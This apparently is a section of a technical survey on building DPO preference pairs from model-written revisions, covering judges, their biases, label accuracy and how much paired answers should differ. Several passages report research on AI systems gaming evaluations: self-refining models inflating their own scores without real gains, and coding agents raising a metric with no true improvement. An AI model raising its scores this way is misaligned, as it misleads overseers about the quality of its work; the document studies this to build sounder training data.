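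Results also depend on how easily a model can verify an answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models without outside feedback. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. On this task, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 17.9% of its answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Its accuracy rose by about one percentage point, but labelling every revision as preferred without checking would have been a mistake in nearly half the pairs where correctness changed.

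Zhang (2026) gives the arithmetic behind this in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* Let $a$ be the share of first attempts that are right, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $H$ the share of right answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta=(1-a)R-aH$$

When Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, it corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because 89% of its first answers were right, so it made 159 new errors and only 122 corrections. At those rates, revision lowers accuracy once more than about 87% of first answers are right. If every revision had been labelled as the better answer, 57% of the pairs whose correctness changed would have had the wrong label.

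Zhang ran 29 open-weight models on three tests and found that revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, gained 25.5 points on GSM8K. Revision corrected 381 of its answers but introduced 44 new errors, which affected 19.1% of the answers it had originally got right.

Revising only attempts with a known fault avoids these new errors. However, the revision can still fail to fix that fault or introduce another, so each pair of attempt and revision needs its own check.

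### Checkers and known answers

The strongest check is to test both versions with a program or an answer key. The pair is worth keeping only if the first attempt fails and the revision passes. If both pass or both fail, the check gives no reason to prefer either.

A rewrite can pass a check without being good, as the one with the unexplained 198 showed. Tests for code have the same weakness, especially if the reviser can see them. An earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, reproduced in *SpecBench* (2026), followed agents that repeatedly optimised code against an automatic measure. In 73.8% of the optimisations on KernelBench, a set of programs for graphics processors, the measure improved with no gain on the real task. The obvious precaution is to show the reviser only some of the tests and use the others to decide which pairs to keep.

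It also helps to ask why the first attempt failed. Zhang found that 650 of 1,319 first attempts by Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model that reasons at length before answering, reached the token limit before the reasoning finished. A checker may mark an attempt wrong for this reason, or because it couldn't find the answer in the text. A pair built on either kind of failure has a correct label, but it mainly teaches the model to be brief or to use a certain format.

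### Human comparison

For qualities that no program can test, the best available check is to have a person compare the two versions without knowing which is the revision. The person who wrote or requested the revision is a poor choice because they have already decided that the text needed changing.

In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026), finance professionals compared model-written briefs about companies and explained what they would improve. A language model then revised the winning briefs in two ways, once using the written critiques and once using only the votes. For 50 briefs, 100 other professionals rated the original and both revisions from 1 to 10 without knowing which was which. The originals averaged 6.87, the revisions from critiques 7.33 and those from votes 7.29.

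The average gain was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence about any single pair. The original had the highest mean rating on 18 of the 50 queries. If every revision had been the chosen answer in a DPO set, at least a third of the labels would have contradicted these ratings, even though experts had written the feedback.

Ling and colleagues also found that weak briefs gained up to four points, while the strongest, rated 9 or 10, lost 2.2 on average. They attribute the losses to needless restructuring. Some of the pattern is probably regression to the mean. Each brief had only about ten ratings, so an unusually high score for an original was partly luck, and its revision would tend to score lower even if the two were equally good. It is still sensible to leave strong answers alone, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

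Having people compare every pair is too expensive for most datasets. Ling and colleagues paid each participant $15 to rate five sets of three briefs, so ten opinions on one query cost about $30. At that price, 20,000 pairs would cost $600,000. A few hundred pairs are affordable and enough to measure how well a cheaper judge performs.

### A separate judge, in both orders

The usual cheaper judge is a language model from a different family than the reviser. If GPT-4 revises a small model's answer and then judges the pair, any preference for its own style favours the revision. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges favour their own text and, more broadly, text they can easily predict. A judge from another family reduces the problem but may not remove it, since models trained on similar data can easily predict similar text.

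Judges also have position bias, a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. *BayesJudge* (2026) measured this by showing each pair of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first. A script that always shows the first attempt before the revision, which is the natural order, would have counted nearly all of those 794 pairs as improvements.

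Position bias varies widely between judges, even within a model family. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the first-shown answer's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge that favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others can still have a win rate near 50%, so it also helps to count how often swapping the order changes the verdict. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compared answers containing advertising, swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average across eight judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reported 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on one set of long texts.

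Judges are likely to show more position bias on revision pairs than on average pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had judges compare texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were for students, and found position bias mostly where the two texts were close in rank. A revision can be very close to the original, for example when it corrects one number and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged.

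The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only when the verdicts agree, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does. Under this rule, a judge that always picks the second answer approves no revisions, but one that guesses at random still approves a quarter of them, so the rule removes position bias more thoroughly than noise.

Pairs with split verdicts are best treated as ties and dropped, because DPO cannot record a tie. Dropping them skews the dataset towards larger changes, since small corrections produce more ties than conspicuous rewrites. If the first attempt wins in both orders, one could reverse the pair and make the revision the rejected answer, but this would train the model to avoid the reviser's mistakes, which it may not make in first attempts.

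#### Length, votes and scores

Length bias needs a separate test, since swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for it. *Reliability without Validity* measures it as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. This is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because a longer answer is sometimes better. A more direct test is to pad some answers with sentences that add nothing and see how often the verdict changes. Length bias is a particular risk with revisions, because adding material is the easiest way to make an answer look helpful. A judge that doesn't penalise padding can contribute to longer answers after training.

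Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority reduces random error. If a judge has a 30% chance of approving any bad revision, and its errors are independent, a majority of five votes approves 16% of bad revisions. But if the judge approves the same 30% every time, the majority does too. This may be why SPaR gained so little from its five-way vote. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) argues that no number of extra comparisons removes a systematic bias, and proposes estimating the biases and correcting for them.

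Some pipelines score each answer separately instead of comparing two. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) had a 7B judge score mathematical solutions from 0 to 1. Solutions below 0.4 went back to the base model for up to five rounds of repair, and a repaired version was kept only if its score rose. The scores had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and only 0.23 with length, which is evidence that the judge was measuring the quality of the solutions.

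Requiring only that the score rise is a weak test when the model writes several revisions of an answer. Suppose five revisions are no better than the original and the scores differ only by chance. The original has the highest of the six scores one time in six, so at least one revision scores higher five times in six. Selecting low-scoring answers for repair makes this worse, because some of them scored low by chance.

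A safer rule is to score the same answers repeatedly to see how much the judge's scores vary, accept a revision only if its score rises by more than that, and score the winning revision again before accepting it. A quarter of the pairs in Mohsin and colleagues' refinement stage had scores less than 0.15 apart. They included these pairs on purpose, to teach fine distinctions, but a noisy judge is also most likely to reverse the label on close pairs.

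### The reviser as its own judge

The weakest check is to ask the model that wrote the revision whether it is an improvement. In *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025), one model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, criticised an answer, revised it and compared the two versions. If it chose the revision, it revised again, for up to ten rounds. Otherwise, it stopped and kept the earlier version.

GPT-4 preferred the results of revising with a judge to those of a loop that simply kept revising in up to 72.5% of comparisons. But the judge became less consistent as the answers improved. When Cayir and colleagues repeated its comparisons in random order, it always preferred the first revision to the original. Within four revisions, its agreement with its earlier verdicts had fallen to 80%. Agreement was near 50% when it compared the last accepted answer with the rejected one that followed, so the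 decision to stop was close to random. These repeated comparisons also measure only consistency, since a judge can make the same mistake each time.

Pairing the original answer with the final one makes the label more likely to be right, because neighbouring answers near the end of such a chain differ by little more than the judge's noise. Refine-n-Judge is not evidence for running DPO on these pairs, since Cayir and colleagues fine-tuned on the final answers alone. This raised Llama 3.1-8B's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 6.9 with the original data to 7.5.

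#### Scores that rise without the quality

The clearest evidence of self-bias comes from *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which tested six models on translation, mathematics and writing that had to include given words. Each model criticised and revised its own output for up to ten rounds, and kept a revision only if it scored it higher than the previous version. Bias was the model's score minus a measure of true quality, averaged over examples. For translation, this measure was usually an automatic comparison with a reference translation, with human ratings as a check.

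A human rater scored 50 translations from Yoruba to English before revision and 50 after ten rounds, on a 25-point scale. The translations had not measurably improved, although automatic measures of fluency had risen. GPT-4 overrated its own work by 8.1 points before revision and 14.6 after, and Gemini by 9.6 and 17.6. In one example, the source sentence says that some mice used to be diabetic and no longer are, but GPT-4 wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it. After two revisions, the English was smoother but the error remained, and GPT-4 had raised its own score from −11 to a perfect 0.

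Favouritism may not explain all of this. If a model's scores contain random error and the loop keeps only revisions whose scores rise, it will collect overrated revisions even if the model doesn't favour its own text. Another experiment by Xu and colleagues fits this explanation. When LLaMA2-7B chose the best of its own translations, it overestimated the winner by 8.8 points with one sample and by 20.9 with 32. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini did improve when a separate model that could see the reference translation marked the errors without supplying corrections.

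Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found a similar disagreement between model and human scores in essay editing. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, one copy of GPT-3.5 scored college application essays and gave advice, and another revised them, for five rounds. Three human annotators rated each version on the same criteria. The model's scores rose and stayed high, while the human ratings levelled off and then fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving by both measures. This is reward hacking, where a process raises its score without raising the quality the score is meant to measure, and here it happened without any training.

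A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay by itself, without the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones. When the judge and the author saw different amounts of the history, the gap also shrank and was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 had the same problem to a lesser degree. So if the same model must revise and judge, it should at least judge in a new conversation that doesn't include the critique or indicate which answer is the revision.

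#### Why a newer study found no self-preference

Guey and Bougault (2026) seem to contradict this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*. They tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. Four mid-tier models answered IFEval prompts, and the official checker identified answers that broke a constraint. The researchers made a small edit to each of these answers and confirmed with the checker that it fixed the fault and broke nothing else. The model that wrote the answer then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. A model from another family made the same decision without seeing that conversation.

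Across 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own work, while fresh models that had not written the drafts rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there was no detectable sign that models resisted edits to their own work. In 38 of the 39 reasons they gave for rejecting an edit, the models that wrote the drafts cited a flaw in it, such as spoiling a limerick's rhyme, and in the other they preferred the original.

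Guey and Bougault acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The fresh models' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they judged, so a strict fresh model could hide some resistance from the model that wrote the draft. Guey and Bougault do not rule out effects smaller than about 13 points, and they did not test frontier models or edits to style and argument.

Both findings can hold because they concern different errors. Every edit in Guey and Bougault's main analysis was good, so it measured how often a model rejects a real improvement. Xu and colleagues measured how far a model overrates text that has not improved. A model that approved every change would show no resistance in Guey and Bougault's analysis, yet it would also accept every bad revision. The tasks differ as well. A missing keyword is easy to see once someone proposes adding it, but a mistranslated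 Yoruba sentence is harder to spot. For preference data, approving a bad revision is the more serious error because it creates a wrong label, whereas rejecting a good one only loses a usable pair.

### How accurate the labels end up

A short calculation shows how much a judge helps. Suppose 60% of revisions are better than their first attempts, and the judge accepts 80% of the better ones and 30% of the others. Of 1,000 revisions, 600 are better and the judge accepts 480 of them. It also accepts 120 of the remaining 400. That leaves 600 pairs, of which 480, or 80%, have the right label. In general, with $q$ as the share of revisions that are better, $s$ as the judge's acceptance rate for those and $f$ as its acceptance rate for the others,

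$$\text{label accuracy}=\frac{qs}{qs+(1-q)f}$$

The table keeps $q$ at 60% and varies the judge.

| Check | Better revisions accepted | Others accepted | Pairs kept per 1,000 | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 60% |
| Judge in the example | 80% | 30% | 600 | 80% |
| Misses no better revision | 100% | 30% | 720 | 83% |
| Half as many false approvals | 80% | 15% | 540 | 89% |
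| Stricter all round | 50% | 10% | 340 | 88% |
| Majority of five, independent errors | 94% | 16% | 630 | 90% |
| Two approvals needed, independent errors | 64% | 9% | 420 | 91% |

Finding every good revision raises the share of correct labels by only three points, while halving the false approvals raises it by nine. The odds that a label is right are the odds before judging, $q/(1-q)$, multiplied by $s/f$, so halving $f$ doubles them. Here the odds are 1.5 × 2.67, or 4 to 1. When generating more first attempts takes little compute, a strict judge is usually worth using even though it throws away good pairs.

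The reviser matters just as much. If only 30% of revisions are better, 53% of labels are correct with the same judge, which is a lower share than with the original reviser and no judge.

The last two rows assume that errors are independent. Suppose instead that half of the 400 revisions that are no better come from a misunderstanding that the reviser and the judge share, and that the judge accepts 80% of those, the same rate as for real improvements. It still accepts 30% of the other half. It then approves 480 better revisions and 220 others, and label accuracy drops from 80% to 69%. Taking a majority of five votes raises accuracy only to 72%, compared with 90% when errors are independent, because the judge repeats the same misunderstanding in each vote.

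Errors shared by the reviser and the judge also harm training more than random errors do. Random wrong labels favour different things, so over thousands of pairs they partly cancel and mainly weaken the signal. (Label smoothing, an adjustment to the loss, is based on assuming roughly this kind of error.) Shared errors consistently push the model the same way. If the reviser and the judge both mistake smooth English for accurate translation, pair after pair rewards fluency over meaning, and DPO trains the model on that preference just as it would on a correct one.

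A judge's approval rate doesn't measure the accuracy of its labels, but people can estimate that accuracy by blindly comparing 200 accepted pairs drawn at random. If they prefer the revision in 160, the estimate is 80%, give or take about 5.5 points, provided that the people are reliable. Sorting the 40 failures by type then shows whether they are unrelated errors or one repeated mistake. To estimate $s$ and $f$ separately, the sample must also include pairs that the judge rejected.

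## How much the two versions should differ

The contrast between a first attempt and its revision can mean how much better the revision is or how much of the text has changed. In the restaurant pair, nearly all the improvement comes from one corrected number, but the changed text also includes new phrasing and the praise of Paris. An editor can also rewrite every sentence without improving the answer.

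Papers on preference data use "contrast" in different senses, so their advice looks more contradictory than it is. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend more contrastive pairs, meaning pairs whose texts overlap more. Zhao and Li also recommend more contrast, but they measure it by how far apart the two texts are. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) mostly mean the gap in quality.

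### Any difference can lower the loss

The DPO loss doesn't distinguish the correction from the other differences between the two versions, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call a credit assignment problem. If the revisions are usually longer than the first attempts, the model can lower its loss by writing longer answers. If they usually have a warmer tone or more headings, it can lower its loss by adopting those too.

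In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer answers with three bold headings to answers with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. With the preference reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and with three headings in both answers, it stayed close to the baseline at 6.1. SFT on the three-heading answers lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4, because the model learned to imitate them. DPO instead trained the model to favour more headings, and the pairs set no upper limit.

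A result from Pan and colleagues helps explain the size of the jump. They derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones from $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Anything more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones becomes more likely, and at β = 0.1 the formula raises the ratio of the two frequencies to the tenth power. Suppose 20% of revisions and 10% of first attempts contain a bulleted list, the answers are otherwise alike, and the reference policy uses a list 10% of the time. The optimal policy under this formula would use a list 99.7% of the time, though real training stops well short of that. The derivation also treats the two answers as independent draws, but a revision depends on its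 first attempt, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

Differences that vary from pair to pair do much less harm. If half the revisions are longer than their first attempts and half are shorter, favouring one length doesn't help lower the loss. Geng and colleagues prove something similar for logistic regression, a much simpler model, in which a student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's. With many input dimensions, the teachers' mistakes are mostly unrelated to the student's, so training rarely reinforces the student's mistakes. With more than 2,000 dimensions, a student that is right 80% of the time improves with at least nine in ten pairs of teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time.

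The irrelevant differences to worry about are those that recur across answers. A single reviser working from a single prompt is likely to produce them, because it tends to make the same kinds of changes to every answer.

When good content appears in both answers but the surrounding text differs, DPO can also raise that content's probability in the chosen answer and lower it in the rejected one. *GAW-PO* (2026) tries to correct this by giving each rejected token its own weight. Keeping the text before and after the correction unchanged avoids much of the problem without a new loss function.

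### The CLAIR experiment

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the case for small changes by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four kinds of pairs. All four used the same 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

- **CLAIR:** Llama's answer is the rejected one, and GPT-4-turbo's revision of it is the chosen one. The prompt asked for a minimal improvement that was clearer, more correct and more engaging, with everything else copied.
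- **On-policy judge:** Llama writes two answers and GPT-4-turbo picks the better one.
- **Off-policy judge:** both answers come from other models, with labels already in UltraFeedback. About 80% of the chosen answers came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- **Stronger Preferred:** Llama's answer is rejected, and a new answer that GPT-4-turbo wrote from the prompt alone is chosen.

Stronger Preferred is the most useful comparison because GPT-4-turbo also wrote its chosen answers, but without starting from Llama's text. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had 29,000 CLAIR pairs left after removing badly formatted outputs and revisions that changed the length too much.

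Token overlap and edit distance both measure how similar the two answers in a pair are. Token overlap is the number of distinct tokens found in both answers, divided by the number found in either. It averaged 43% for CLAIR, 39% for the on-policy judge, 24% for Stronger Preferred and 18% for the off-policy judge. Edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other, averaged 1,108 for CLAIR, 1,258 for the on-policy judge, 1,607 for Stronger Preferred and 1,203 for the off-policy judge.

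CLAIR's pairs overlap by four points more than on-policy judged pairs and differ by 150 fewer characters, although D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say that CLAIR wins by a wide margin. An edit of 1,108 characters is a long paragraph's worth of changes, so the experiment provides little evidence about truly minimal edits.

Each training run lasted 18 epochs with β at 0.1. After every epoch, the researchers tested the model on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before this training, the model scored 41.45% and 40.5% respectively. The table shows changes in percentage points for DPO and for APO-zero, a loss from the same paper that explicitly pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down. "Best" is the best of the 18 checkpoints and "mean" is their average. The AlpacaEval column shows the change in length-controlled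 win rate, averaged over the two best checkpoints, and the last column shows the change in answer length in characters.

| Pairs | Loss | June best | June mean | August best | August mean | AlpacaEval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 | +2.65 | +966 |
| CLAIR | APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 | +5.08 | +520 |
| On-policy judge | DPO | +4.00 | +0.56 | +5.20 | +2.71 | +4.98 | +341 |
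| On-policy judge | APO-zero | +4.65 | +0.02 | +5.35 | +2.19 | +5.51 | +484 |
| Off-policy judge | DPO | +1.10 | −0.74 | +4.30 | +2.85 | +2.94 | −158 |
| Off-policy judge | APO-zero | +0.80 | −1.99 | +4.65 | +1.26 | −2.42 | −395 |
| Stronger Preferred | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 | −2.89 | +597 |
| Stronger Preferred | APO-zero | −1.70 | −2.72 | −4.85 | −12.02 | +0.89 | +243 |

The paper's main result is a gain of 7.65 from CLAIR with APO-zero, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. This combination had the highest mean on both versions of the test.

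CLAIR's advantage disappears with plain DPO. On the June version, CLAIR gained 0.55 points at best, against 4.00 for on-policy judged pairs, and its average checkpoint was worse than the untrained model. On the August version, the two scored about the same, and on AlpacaEval the judged pairs did better. So this experiment gives no reason to expect CLAIR's revisions to beat judged samples with the DPO loss.

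Length may be part of the explanation. After DPO on CLAIR pairs, answers grew by 966 characters, almost twice as much as with APO-zero. GPT-4-turbo was instructed to make answers more engaging, and the length filter removed only the most extreme changes. If the remaining revisions tended to be longer than the originals, DPO could lower its loss by lengthening the answers.

CLAIR was also sensitive to the choice among the other losses. In June, a paired version of KTO, another preference loss, gained 2.15 points at best, while APO-down, which lowers the probability of both answers, lost 1.05. SFT on the revisions gained 0.65. (That SFT result matches the one for on-policy judged pairs to the last digit, including the standard deviation, so one of them may be a copying error.)

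The comparison with Stronger Preferred is more favourable to revision. GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers in both datasets, so the quality gaps were probably similar, but only the revisions kept much of Llama's text. With DPO, CLAIR's best checkpoint was 5.55 points ahead in June and 8.15 ahead in August. This is the paper's best evidence for revising an answer instead of replacing it, and the advantage holds for both losses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also found that the probabilities of held-out answers moved in much the same way on the two datasets, so tracking these alone would not have revealed that one model was getting worse.

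The +7.65 gain should be treated with some caution. It comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, selected on the same test used to report the gain, and with 988 questions a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A little over half of the gain comes from 267 trivia questions, on which accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. Accuracy fell from 43.7% to 39.0% on the 231 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The model is unlikely to have learned that many facts from revisions of unrelated answers. It may have become more willing to commit to an answer, or started phrasing answers in ways the automatic grader accepted more often.

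The AlpacaEval results are no easier to interpret. The largest gain, 7.63 points, came from on-policy judged pairs with APO-down. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust this benchmark less, partly because its length correction estimates how a model would do with shorter answers, and there is little data to base that estimate on if the model never writes any.

### How large the quality gap should be

Geng and colleagues tested how the gap in quality affects training. They took seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs, with the larger model's answer as the chosen one. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model, on each dataset, and used GPT-4o to score a sample of each Qwen model's answers from 1 to 5. The trained models' benchmark results improved as the average gap between the paired Qwen models' scores grew to about 0.55 points,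 and then levelled off.

In experiments by Geng and colleagues, the chosen answers did not have to be better than the model's own. Training on chosen answers from a 3B Qwen model and rejected answers from a 1.5B one raised the model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3B model scored only 57.5. The original Tülu 3 preference data, with answers from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0. Geng and colleagues conclude that a model can learn from the difference between two weak answers even when imitating the better one would make it worse, which they call the delta learning hypothesis.

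Training on two of the datasets made the 8B model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model, and the probabilities of both answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that even the rejected answers were much better than anything the 8B model wrote, so DPO was steering it away from good behaviour. Revision pairs made from the current policy's own attempts avoid this problem, because the rejected answers are exactly as good as what the policy writes.

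Pan and colleagues began with the same 8B model but found that the quality of the chosen answer mattered more than the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. They used a reward model to sort several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt into five levels of quality. When they always chose the best answer, rejecting the second best instead of the worst lowered the AlpacaEval win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%. When they always rejected the worst answer, raising the chosen answer from the second-lowest level to the highest increased the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. In another set of runs, better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed about the same, but a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were identical.

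These results conflict on whether the chosen answers need to be good, partly because the benchmarks differ. In the runs where AlpacaEval rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points, GSM8K rose by only 0.7 to 2.8, and Geng and colleagues average over many tests like GSM8K. But the 3B-over-1.5B pairs also brought AlpacaEval to 36.1%, about the same as Pan and colleagues' best pairs. The comparison is loose because Geng and colleagues used more than six times as many prompts, but it counts against the claim that the quality of the chosen answers sets a ceiling on the trained model's performance.

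The disagreement matters less than it seems for revision pairs, because for a given first attempt, a better revision both improves the chosen answer and widens the gap. The question comes up mainly when there are several first attempts to choose from. Picking the worst one widens the gap, but this adds little according to Pan and colleagues' figures, and a worse attempt probably needs more rewriting. The effort is better spent on improving the revision.

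The gap between the two versions also varies from pair to pair within a dataset. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate pairs of mathematical solutions on five qualities, such as whether each step follows from the one before. Training an 8B model on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps matched or beat training on all 16,500, which suggests that it is safe to discard pairs with smaller gaps.

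In the same paper, training on pairs where the chosen solution was right and the rejected one wrong raised the average mathematics score from about 71.1% to 73.0%. Training on pairs that preferred a wrong solution to a right one also raised the score slightly, so an improvement after DPO doesn't prove that the model learned the intended preference. Training a second copy on the same pairs with the labels swapped can test this and takes fairly little compute.

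#### Whether the rejected answer should be the model's own

Rejected answers can work better when they come from a smaller model, although people who build revision pairs normally assume that the model's own failures are best. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, compared the two on programming and mathematics. They kept the chosen answers fixed and took the rejected ones, all of which had failed an automatic check, from either the model being trained or a smaller model. A 14B model solved 59.7% of a set of programming problems when trained against its own failures and 63.3% when trained against those of a 1B Llama model. Smaller models' failures also gave better results for models of other sizes, from 7B to 72B.

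Their explanation is that a model learns only a narrow lesson from a near miss. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. One faulty attempt returns the smallest number. Another returns the largest, except when every number is negative, when it returns zero. The second attempt is almost identical to the correct program, so from that pair the model learns only that the zero is wrong. From the first attempt, paired with the correct program, it learns the difference between largest and smallest. Which lesson is more useful depends on what the model still gets wrong.

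Cai and colleagues used separate solutions by GPT-4o as the chosen programs, so their results don't show what would happen if the chosen answer were a corrected version of the rejected one. The results are evidence against assuming that a model's own mistakes always make the best rejected answers. They also suggest that a set of revision pairs needs to cover many kinds of error, because each pair may teach only a small correction.

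### When the two answers are too alike

Zhao and Li argue that pairs can also have too little contrast, because two answers sampled from the same policy often share errors and style, which leaves little for DPO to learn from. They address this with Reflective Preference Optimization, in which the model writes the second answer with the help of a hint.

In a comparison of three methods using the same rejected answers, the KL divergence between preferred and rejected answers averaged 0.293 for hinted answers, 0.172 for ordinary self-generated pairs, and 0.153 for pairs in the style of earlier methods that have a stronger model or a person correct the output. Those corrections are the closest of the three to ordinary revision, so judging quality by divergence would make revision look like the worst option.

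That conclusion doesn't follow, because divergence measures how different the answers are, not whether one is better. A good description of a photograph and a recipe for soup would have very high divergence. The hinted answer is also a fresh draft, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fixing the error from the effect of changing more of the text.

Zhao and Li's theoretical argument has a similar weakness. They point out that two samples from the same policy have the same log-probability on average, and they treat this as a missing preference margin. But the DPO margin starts at zero for every pair, with or without a hint. A pair of equally probable answers is still useful if one is right and the other is wrong.

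In tests on a 7B vision-language model, the method cut the share of image descriptions with a hallucination from 34.7% to 10.5%, compared with 14.5% for a version without hints. Some of this reduction came from two extra loss terms, since hinted pairs without them only brought the share down to 13.7%.

A pair is of little use if both answers contain the same error, so the revision needs to fix it. Changing more of the surrounding text adds nothing and can do harm, as in SPaR's story task. Most of the apparent conflict over contrast comes from using the word for both the gap in quality and the amount of text changed. A clear gap in quality helps, and so does leaving the rest of the answer alone.

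### Damaging a correct answer

One can also start with a good answer and make it worse. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this for mathematics in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, using a method called RISE. They found that about 75% of the errors a 7B model made were small slips inside an otherwise sensible step, such as a miscalculation or a dropped term.

For each problem, the model wrote five solutions, and the researchers kept one that was correct and one that was wrong. The same model then inserted an error into each step of the correct solution by replacing, swapping or deleting something. Each edit changed only about ten tokens, and a filter on edit distance removed larger edits. In these pairs, the original step was the chosen answer and the altered step was the rejected one. Training combined them with the ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and added an SFT term that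 applied whenever the chosen answer's probability fell below its starting value.

| Training pairs for Qwen2-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.4 | 52.2 |
| Correct and incorrect samples only | 88.3 | 58.2 |
| Damaged steps only | 88.0 | 58.1 |
| Both | 88.4 | 59.9 |

Damaged steps worked about as well as sampled failures, and combining them gave a further 1.7 points on MATH. Unlike ordinary DPO, the combined training also reduced both substitution errors and dropped terms. Qwen did best with one damaged step per problem and got worse with more, while Llama-3.1-8B did best with three.

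This approach has two advantages over revision. The label is very likely to be right, because breaking a calculation is much easier than repairing one, and the size of the change is easy to control. However, it needs a correct answer to start from, so it can't teach the model to solve problems that it always gets wrong. The inserted errors may also differ from the model's own. The two methods complement each other, because a pipeline can revise failed attempts and damage some of those that pass.

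### Which pairs to keep

Some filters check both the quality gap and the similarity of the text. For a task of rewording people's explanations of events, *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) required a gap of at least 0.5 in the judge's scores. It also dropped pairs with a ROUGE-L score above 0.95, which means the two answers shared nearly all their words in the same order. The 0.5 threshold applies only to that judge and scale.

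The similarity limit is a poor fit for revision pairs. It would discard a pair in which the reviser corrected one digit in a long solution, which may be the best pair in the dataset. *GAW-PO* notes that very small edits risk likelihood displacement, but this calls for monitoring rather than automatic removal. The limit also wouldn't remove revisions that change too much.

For revisions, it is better to ask whether each change contributes to the improvement. That leads to a simple rule:

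- **Drop** the pair if the revision is not clearly better, however much the text has changed.
- **Keep** it if the revision is clearly better and nearly all the changes contribute to that. A large rewrite is fine if the fault was large, for example if the steps of a recipe were in the wrong order.
- **Revise again** if the revision is clearly better but also contains unrelated changes. Give the reviser both versions and ask it to restore the original wording wherever the improvement doesn't depend on the new wording. Then repeat the quality check, and drop the pair if the second try fails too.

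| Prompt | First attempt | Revision | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg for a runny yolk? | "Boil it for 16 minutes, then cool it in cold water." | "Boil it for 6 minutes, then cool it in cold water." | Keep. One number changed, and it was the error. |
| A train leaves at 2:50 and takes 80 minutes. When does it arrive? | "It arrives at 3:40." | "Great question! It arrives at 4:10. Remember to check for delays before you travel." | Revise again. The time is now right, but the greeting and the advice would also be rewarded. |
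| Tell my team that the meeting is now on Thursday. | "The meeting has moved to Thursday." | "Please note that the meeting will now take place on Thursday." | Drop. The wording is different but no better. |

In the second example, the reviser should return "It arrives at 4:10."

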